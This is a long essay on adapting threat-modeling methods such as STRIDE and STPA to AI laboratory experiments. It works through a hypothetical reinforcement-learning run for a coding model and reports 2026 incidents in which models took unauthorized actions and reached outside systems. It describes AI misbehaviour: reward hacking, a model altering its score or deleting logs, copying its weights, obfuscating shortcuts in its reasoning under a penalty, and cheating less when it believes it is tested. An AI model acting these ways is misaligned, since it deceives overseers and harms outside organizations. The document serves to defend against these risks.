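Several researchers have adapted threat modeling to AI, but few tests of their methods exist. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) searched the literature and chose three methods to try on one company's product, which reads customers' emails and attachments and uses a language model to help write market reports. The product's diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties, which would give 166 cells in the standard STRIDE table. The researchers examined only the processes that use the language model and the data going in and out of them.

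They compared the results with OWASP's list of ten main security risks for applications that use language models, nine of which applied to this product. Two methods, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, covered four of the nine: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, poisoned data or models, and requests that use up too much computing power. The third, the AI-as-a-Service framework, covered all of these except prompt injection.

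None of the three methods covered "excessive agency", which means giving a model more freedom or permissions than it needs. This may be the most important category on the list for AI research, since it describes the insider problem almost exactly. The methods also missed supply-chain risks, such as a flaw in another company's model or software library. The incidents at Anthropic came from an environment that a partner had built, so a team relying on one of these methods might not have thought to check it.

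The evidence covers a single product, and the researchers had to judge which findings matched which category. They were deliberately strict, so they may have undercounted matches. But looser matching probably wouldn't change the result for excessive agency, because the methods include little that would prompt anyone to consider it.

Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They liked ThreatFinderAI best, possibly because it comes with software that automates part of the work. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". The developers wanted templates, a short training session and integration with their existing task tracker. Developers in earlier studies of ordinary threat modeling wanted similar things. None of the seven had used the methods, so their ratings of how much effort each would take are guesses.

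### Designs that change every day

Software companies cope with fast releases by reviewing only what has changed. This is harder in research, where someone may change the data, the scoring and the tools several times a week in response to results. Microsoft says that model updates, new tools and changes in how agents behave outpace its traditional reviews. Changes in behavior are the hardest to handle, because a model can learn to do something new without anyone editing the design, and the team's diagram of the system can still be accurate afterward.

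A reviewer could approve limits instead of a fixed design. For example, the team might get permission for any run that uses a particular model, has no internet access and ends within two days. Researchers could then change anything else and would need another review only to exceed a limit. Software can enforce limits like these, as Google's automated checks do for risky code. But the reviewer has to consider the worst run that the limits allow, which may be much worse than the one the team plans.

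### A short record of failures

STRIDE's table of which threats to look for drew on records of real vulnerabilities. AI researchers have no comparable records. Microsoft acknowledges that AI brings new risks "without decades of hardened best practices". A team that uses a list of prompts to review an AI experiment therefore can't tell whether the list covers most of what goes wrong.

Companies have started to build a record of incidents. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The publication list of Anthropic's Alignment team also includes an October 2026 report on unintended actions by models in tests and internal use.

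An AI laboratory can search logs of old runs for a kind of failure that nobody had thought of at the time, whereas Microsoft had no such logs when it wrote its first list of threats. But four incidents in environments from the same partner are a narrow basis for a list of prompts. They are useful for writing a question about internet access but provide almost no information about poisoned training data. The search was also designed to find internet access, so it would have missed harm that stayed within the company's own network. And because Claude reviewed transcripts of other Claude models, it may have shared some of their blind spots.

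### STPA, a method that needs no attacker

Many hazards in AI research involve no attacker. A researcher may point a run at the wrong folder, or a tired colleague may ignore an alarm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard-analysis method that engineers use in aviation, railways and other industries. It doesn't require anyone to imagine an attacker, unlike its security version, STPA-Sec. STPA's basic idea is that accidents happen when the controls on a system are inadequate, even if no part has broken.

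Mylius applies it to an AI agent that helps a company's researchers write code and run experiments. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid, such as the theft of confidential code, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions.
2. Draw who or what controls what. The diagram includes people and teams as well as software, with one set of arrows for commands and another for the information that comes back.
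3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen, and turn the causes into safety requirements.

The third step always uses the same four questions. Here they are for the command to shut the agent down.

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The agent is sending out code and staff let it continue |
| What if somebody gives it? | Staff shut the agent down when nothing is wrong, and research stops |
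| What if it comes at the wrong time? | Staff act only after the code has left the company |
| What if it lasts for the wrong length of time? | Staff keep the agent off long after they have dealt with the problem |

The last step identifies causes that an analyst might not find by asking about attackers. Staff may delay the shutdown because a deadline is close. A command to clear the agent's memory may fail because of a bug, and the failure may go unnoticed because no one checks that the memory is empty. An agent may persuade the human auditor that suspicious work is fine, but only if it can communicate with the auditor and the auditor is open to persuasion.

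Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, also adapted STPA to AI. Their PHASE guideline covers both the development of a system and its later use, and takes account of how hard it is to know what an AI system can do. They found that it helped detect possible sources of harm at both stages.

### Is security review the wrong template?

Mylius's analysis provides much of the case against using security review as a template, though Mylius doesn't argue against security review itself. STPA's supporters criticize older engineering methods for splitting a system into components, because some dangers come only from how the components interact. STRIDE per element also splits a system into components. Its table of threats by element type has no place for a deadline that makes staff slow to press the stop button, because a deadline isn't a process, a data store or a data flow.

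Security reviewers also mostly protect the system on the diagram from outsiders, but a risky AI experiment may endanger people outside the system. The organizations whose systems Claude entered had no part in the tests and wouldn't have appeared on a diagram of them. A team could fill in every cell, find that its own data was safe, and approve the run without considering outsiders.

These are good reasons to change the prompts but little else in the routine, since STPA also starts with a diagram and a fixed set of questions about each part. A team that already holds a short threat modeling session could add STPA's four questions for its most important commands, such as stopping the run, and list the outsiders the run could harm. This would take minutes and wouldn't require learning a new method.

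STPA also depends on threat modeling, even though it is a rival method. Mylius's example assumes an existing threat model and 18 identified hazards, then follows one hazard through the remaining steps. The analysts who applied STPA-Sec to a ship also needed separate threat modeling. In the 2026 incidents, models exploited vulnerabilities in computer systems, which is what security specialists know best.

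The two approaches also take very different amounts of time. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of one service. They found defects, and fixing these in time would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If "part-time" means half their working hours, the study took about 800 hours, compared with Toreon's average of 69 expert hours for a full threat model. Mylius replies that a company can start with its worst potential losses and reuse much of the analysis. That makes STPA attractive for something that many experiments share, such as the system that runs and monitors a laboratory's agents, but it is much too slow for a single experiment that lasts a few days.

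Mylius also defends the 800 hours of work by citing research that defects become exponentially more expensive to fix later in development. Menzies and colleagues showed that the evidence for that claim is weak. A better defense is that a single serious incident could cost far more than the work.

Nobody has yet compared the two methods on real AI experiments. Mylius found causes that an earlier safety argument for the same scenario had left out, but that argument was a sketch that wasn't meant to be complete. Mylius suggests a trial in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat that worries a company, then compare the results with those from its current methods. If the company also recorded the hours spent, it would learn how long each additional hazard took to find.

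## What would a short hazard review of an AI experiment look like?

Suppose an AI laboratory plans to make a coding model better at fixing bugs through a reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Each task is a program with a bug. The model writes out its reasoning, runs commands, edits the code and submits the result. A grader gives it 1 point if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if not. A second model then reviews what the coding model produced, and the grader subtracts 2 points if the second model spots a shortcut, such as deleting a failing test. The run will last four days, and the laboratory doesn't plan to release the trained model.

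In *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reports that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the 2026 incidents. Models trained in such environments can learn "reward hacking", which means earning the score in a way the developers didn't intend.

### The parts and the flows

The run has seven parts:

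- The model
- The training job, which hands out tasks and adjusts the model after each score
- The grader
- The tool environment, a closed system where the model runs its commands
- The logs
- The stored weights, which are saved copies of the numbers that make up the model
- The outside network, where the tool environment gets software packages

Seven flows connect them:

1. The training job sends the model a task.
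2. The model sends commands to the tool environment and gets the results back.
3. The tool environment downloads packages from the outside network.
4. The grader collects the model's text and the finished code.
5. The grader sends a score to the training job.
6. The model and the tool environment write to the logs.
7. The training job saves the updated weights every three hours.

The team draws a trust boundary around the model and its tool environment because the model can change almost anything inside. For each data flow, the team then asks what happens if it fails by accident, if the model exploits it, and if a person tampers with it.

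| Flow | Accident | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tasks | A task is impossible because its tests contain a mistake | The model cheats on tasks it can't solve | Someone adds tasks that reward insecure code |
| 2. Commands | The environment includes a shared folder, and the model deletes colleagues' files | The model finds a leftover password and logs in to other machines | An employee uses the environment to hide their own activity |
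| 3. Downloads | A wrong setting opens the whole internet | The model gets into another organization's systems | An attacker publishes a malicious package |
| 4. Work to be graded | The penalty applies to the wrong text | The model writes code that passes the tests without fixing the bug | Someone weakens the tests to make the results look better |
| 5. Scores | A bug rewards failure | The model changes its own score | Someone alters the scores to favor their own method |
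| 6. Logs | The disk fills up and logging stops | The model deletes the record of what it did | An employee deletes the record of a mistake |
| 7. Weights | Colleagues start using the unfinished model | The model copies its weights elsewhere | Someone steals the weights |

The team picks the most worrying hazard in each row and gives it a response and an owner. A real record would have people's names instead of job titles.

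| Flow | Hazard | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible tasks teach the model to cheat | Let the model report a task as impossible for a small reward | Author of the tasks |
| 2 | The model logs in to other machines | Search the environment for passwords and delete them | Infrastructure engineer |
| 3 | The model reaches outside systems | Copy the packages to an internal server, block all outside traffic, and try to load a web page before the run starts | Security engineer |
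| 4 | The penalty teaches the model to hide its shortcuts | Apply the penalty to the code only, and print the exact text the second model receives for 20 tasks | Author of the grader |
| 5 | The model changes its own score | Run the grader on a machine the model can't reach | Author of the grader |
| 6 | Logging stops and nobody notices | Pause the run if no log entry arrives for ten minutes | Owner of the run |
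| 7 | Colleagues use the unfinished model | Save the weights in a folder that only the team can open | Training engineer |

Each of the other 14 cells also needs a decision, but it can be short. For example, the team might write down that it is leaving the risk of weight theft to the company's general security staff.

Some responses need more thought than fits in a table. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as part of OpenAI's explanation of its own incident. Suppose the model in the example has a safe exit: it earns 0.1 points for reporting a task as impossible. A shortcut earns 1 point if the second model misses it and −1 if it doesn't. If the second model catches a share *d* of shortcuts, a shortcut earns 1 − 2*d* points on average, so reporting the task pays better only if *d* is above 45 percent. A safe exit therefore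 doesn't help much unless the second model is also fairly good at catching shortcuts. The reward also encourages the model to give up on any task it has less than a 10 percent chance of solving.

A company can handle flow 3 centrally so that its teams don't have to. Nolan reports that Anthropic now blocks most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, so a team there would have to ask for a connection instead of remembering to block one. The record should still include who will contact outsiders if the model gets out. Hugging Face reported the July 2026 attack to the police before learning that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

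### Google's misapplied penalty

The hazard in flow 4 comes from a real accident. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), language about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent over the run.

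If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and those not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it was going well. Language about shortcuts stayed about as common throughout a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run.

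A reviewer who asked which text the penalty applied to might have caught the mistake before the run, though this is an inference. Someone would also have had to check the answer, because a team that believed its penalty covered only the code would have confidently said so. The response for flow 4 therefore includes printing the text that the penalty applies to.

A reviewer should also consider that a penalty on reasoning may be deliberate. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a weaker model could detect a stronger one's reward hacking by reading its chain of thought, or written reasoning, and that this could work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the reward was a natural next step, and it improved the agents as long as training didn't optimize too hard against the monitor. Google has decided against the practice, and Dragan and Popa (2026),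 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accidental run as an example of why.

Applying the penalty only to the code may not be enough either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes training a small model on text puzzles with a penalty for using a certain word in its final answer. Such a penalty can also affect the reasoning, because the model writes its answer after its reasoning. Reasoning that looks innocent tends to lead to an innocent-looking answer, and training then reinforces both. The team in the example should therefore have someone also check 50 high-scoring solutions a day for shortcuts without looking at the reasoning. Comparing these findings with the model's reasoning would show whether it had started to hide the shortcuts.

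### Which runs get a meeting

A laboratory that starts hundreds of runs a month can't discuss each one for an hour. As at the software companies that sort features with a form, every run's owner could answer a few questions, which should take about two minutes:

- Can the model use tools, or reach anything outside its own environment?
- Does the run remove any of the model's usual safeguards, or train it in a dangerous skill such as hacking?
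- Does the run change what the model gets rewarded or penalized for?
- Will anyone outside the team use the resulting model?
- Will the run continue while its owner can't be reached?

If every answer is no, the run can start. Any yes leads to a one-hour meeting, unless the run stays within limits a reviewer has already approved. The coding run needs a meeting because the model has tools and the grader has a new penalty.

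Three people attend: the owner of the run, an engineer who knows the infrastructure, and a reviewer from another team. They could spend 10 minutes correcting the diagram, 35 on the 21 questions, and 15 agreeing on responses and who will carry them out. That leaves 100 seconds per question, so they should start with the flows that could harm people outside the laboratory. They will still miss some hazards, which is one reason to block outside traffic whatever they find.

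A full review is for runs that could do serious harm if one assumption were wrong. A laboratory might require it when a model with tools runs without its usual safeguards, or when the laboratory first gives tools to a model more capable than any it has used. The rule shouldn't depend on whether the team plans to allow internet access, because the models in Anthropic's four incidents weren't supposed to have any, and an honest owner would have answered no to that question. The review would take three people two days, and they should spend most of that time testing the real environment.

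### Stopping, exceptions and reopening

Anyone at the laboratory should be able to stop a run without asking permission or proving that something is wrong. In the example, a mistaken stop loses at most three hours of training, because the training job can resume from the last saved weights. The stop button has to shut down both the training job and the tool environment, where a command that the model has already started may otherwise keep running.

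Software has to do the same at night. Nolan reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that window. Anthropic's tool blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking first is safer when harm could happen quickly, since a model that issues a command every two seconds could run 900 in half an hour. But it also interrupts more harmless work, so the team in the example might block outside connections immediately and use the slower rule for ambiguous signs, such as a sudden jump in scores.

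Restarting an experiment should be harder than stopping it. The owner and the outside reviewer would both have to agree to restart, and they would record what had changed. Anthropic took a similar approach after its incidents. It resumed most of its reinforcement learning but kept some high-risk environments paused until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

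Some teams will need an exception. Suppose the coding team can't copy one package to the internal server in time and wants to download it during the run. The record would state who approved the exception, why, and what temporary safeguard applies, such as allowing connections to that one address only. The exception would expire when the run ends or after 30 days, whichever comes first. The software that launches runs should enforce the expiry by blocking any further run with the connection open. A renewal would need approval from someone more senior, so that teams can't keep renewing the same exception out of habit.

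The team will change the run as it learns, and most changes shouldn't need another meeting. It can adjust the number of tasks or the speed of learning as it likes. These changes would reopen the review:

- A new tool, permission or network connection
- Any change to what the grader sees, rewards or penalizes
- A more capable starting model
- Use of the weights by another team
- A new kind of shortcut, or a jump in scores that nobody can explain

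Only the affected flows need another review. If the team adds a web browser, for instance, the three attendees can go through flows 2 and 3 again in ten minutes.

### What it would cost

Here is the monthly cost for a laboratory that starts 400 runs. All the numbers are assumptions.

| Check | Number per month | People | Time each | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 400 | 1 | 2 minutes | 13 |
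| Meeting | 40 | 3 | 1 hour | 120 |
| Full review | 4 | 3 | 2 days of 8 hours | 192 |
| Total | | | | 325 |

That is roughly the working time of two full-time employees, or 49 minutes per run. The figure excludes preparation and implementing the responses. The four full reviews take more time than everything else combined, so the total depends mostly on how strictly the laboratory limits their number. With eight full reviews instead of four, the total would be 517 hours.

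The outside reviewer is the most likely bottleneck. One person who attended every meeting and every full review would spend 104 hours a month on them, or 65 percent of a 160-hour month. If the number of meetings doubled, that would rise to 90 percent, and teams would start to wait. The laboratory would do better to train a second reviewer before that happens.

For comparison, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. If a two-week pause left just 50 researchers without useful work, they would lose 4,000 hours, about as much time as the reviews would take in a year. Nobody knows whether such reviews would have prevented either incident, but by this estimate they would save about as much time as they took if they prevented one such incident a year.

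The laboratory should also spend a few hours checking a sample of the questionnaires. Each month an expert could check 18 of the 356 runs that needed nothing further. If the expert found no mistakes in three months, the laboratory could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below about 5 percent. A rate just under that could still let through as many as 19 risky runs a month, so the automatic blocks still matter for unreviewed runs.

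### When AI agents run the experiments

The estimate assumes that people propose the runs, which is becoming less true. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes a project in which Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models without supervision. Working on ten kinds of misbehavior one at a time, Claude found fixes for all ten that improved the target benchmarks without making the models less capable.

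If agents raised the number of runs to 4,000 a month and the same proportions needed review, the scheme would take about 3,250 person-hours a month, or 20 full-time employees. A laboratory would instead have to review each project once and set limits that cover everything the agent does within it. For example, the agent might be allowed to use only a particular small model, with no outside network access and at most 50 hours of computing time per run.

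The agent shouldn't supply the answers that decide whether it needs a review, because an agent rewarded for finishing experiments might learn to describe them in ways that avoid a meeting. Software can read the network settings and permissions directly instead. The agent might also learn to split one large run into several small ones that each stay under the limit, so the limits should apply to the total as well as to each run. A person should own the project, and only people should be able to grant exceptions or change the limits.

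An agent that runs experiments also adds a flow to the diagram, since it may write the grader for the model it is training. If the agent's goal is good results, writing an easy grader is the quickest way to get them. Someone else should write the tests that determine whether the experiment worked.

Newer models may need less monitoring, but some of their improvement may depend on whether they think they are being tested. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated 34 percent of the time. When an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, it cheated 7 percent of the time. The same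 line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it. peralice spent a couple of days on this one task and calls the result very tentative, but it is still a good reason not to relax the limits on the basis of test scores alone.

### Could a model write the review?

A model could probably write a useful first draft. It can read the run's code and settings, draw the diagram and suggest an answer for each of the 21 cells. Similar tools have already found most of the known flaws in practice applications. A model might also find things that people at a meeting can't, such as a line of code that passes the reasoning to the grader.

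The main risk in a short hazard review is producing a long list of hazards that sound serious but aren't real. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior that the researchers had planted. When they rewarded the investigator for alarming findings, or for concluding that a behavior was present, it learned to manufacture evidence or claim things it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model. They also had to include models with nothing planted, or the investigator raised too many false alarms. When these made up half the training, a small investigator matched a much larger one overall and almost never flagged a clean model.

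A laboratory would make a similar mistake if it chose its drafting model by how many hazards the model found. If a draft contains ten false hazards and the group spends two minutes on each, they take up a third of a one-hour meeting.

People also tend to accept a model's output, so the three attendees should spend five minutes writing down their own worries before they open the draft. The draft should preferably come from a model of a different family than the one in the experiment, so that the two don't miss the same hazards. The decision to start should remain with a person who can explain it without referring to the draft.

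### Testing the scheme

A laboratory could measure how many hazards its review meetings miss by planting some in the plans under review. Adamov and colleagues tested their tools on applications with known flaws, and the same method works for human reviewers. Over a year, security staff would write 40 realistic run plans with one serious hazard each and 40 with none. They would mix these with the ordinary plans without telling the reviewers which were which. Someone who knew which plans were dangerous would have to make sure they never ran.

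Suppose the reviewers find 24 of the 40 planted hazards, or 60 percent. With so few plans, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 75 percent. With only ten plans and six hazards found, the range would be 26 to 88 percent, which is too wide to be much use. The clean plans show how often reviewers raise false alarms.

The hazards could come from real accidents, such as a penalty that covers the reasoning or a test environment with an open connection, or from experiments. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training environments with deliberate loopholes. In one, harmful and harmless prompts had different writing styles, and the models learned to behave safely in what looked like a test but not in realistic situations. A reviewer could catch that by asking what else differs between the two sets of prompts. Reviewers will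 probably be better at spotting hazards like these, which someone has already seen, than new ones.

The automatic protections need tests too. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release didn't reveal misbehavior as severe as the incidents. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted area. A laboratory could run a similar exercise inside a second, securely closed environment to see whether the monitor detects the violation and how long the run takes to stop. It shouldn't tell the model about the test, given what peralice found.

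Planting hazards tests what reviewers notice, but not whether the meetings make the runs safer. To test that, the laboratory could keep reviewing the riskiest runs and randomly assign half of the borderline ones to get a meeting and the other half to get only the questionnaire. Someone who didn't know which runs had had a meeting would then check each borderline run for blocked connections, missing logs, grading errors and undisclosed shortcuts.

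If 20 percent of the runs without a meeting had such a problem and meetings cut this to 10 percent, the laboratory would need about 200 runs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 40 borderline runs a month, the trial would take ten months. As in a trial at a software company, assigning whole teams at random would be better but would require more runs.
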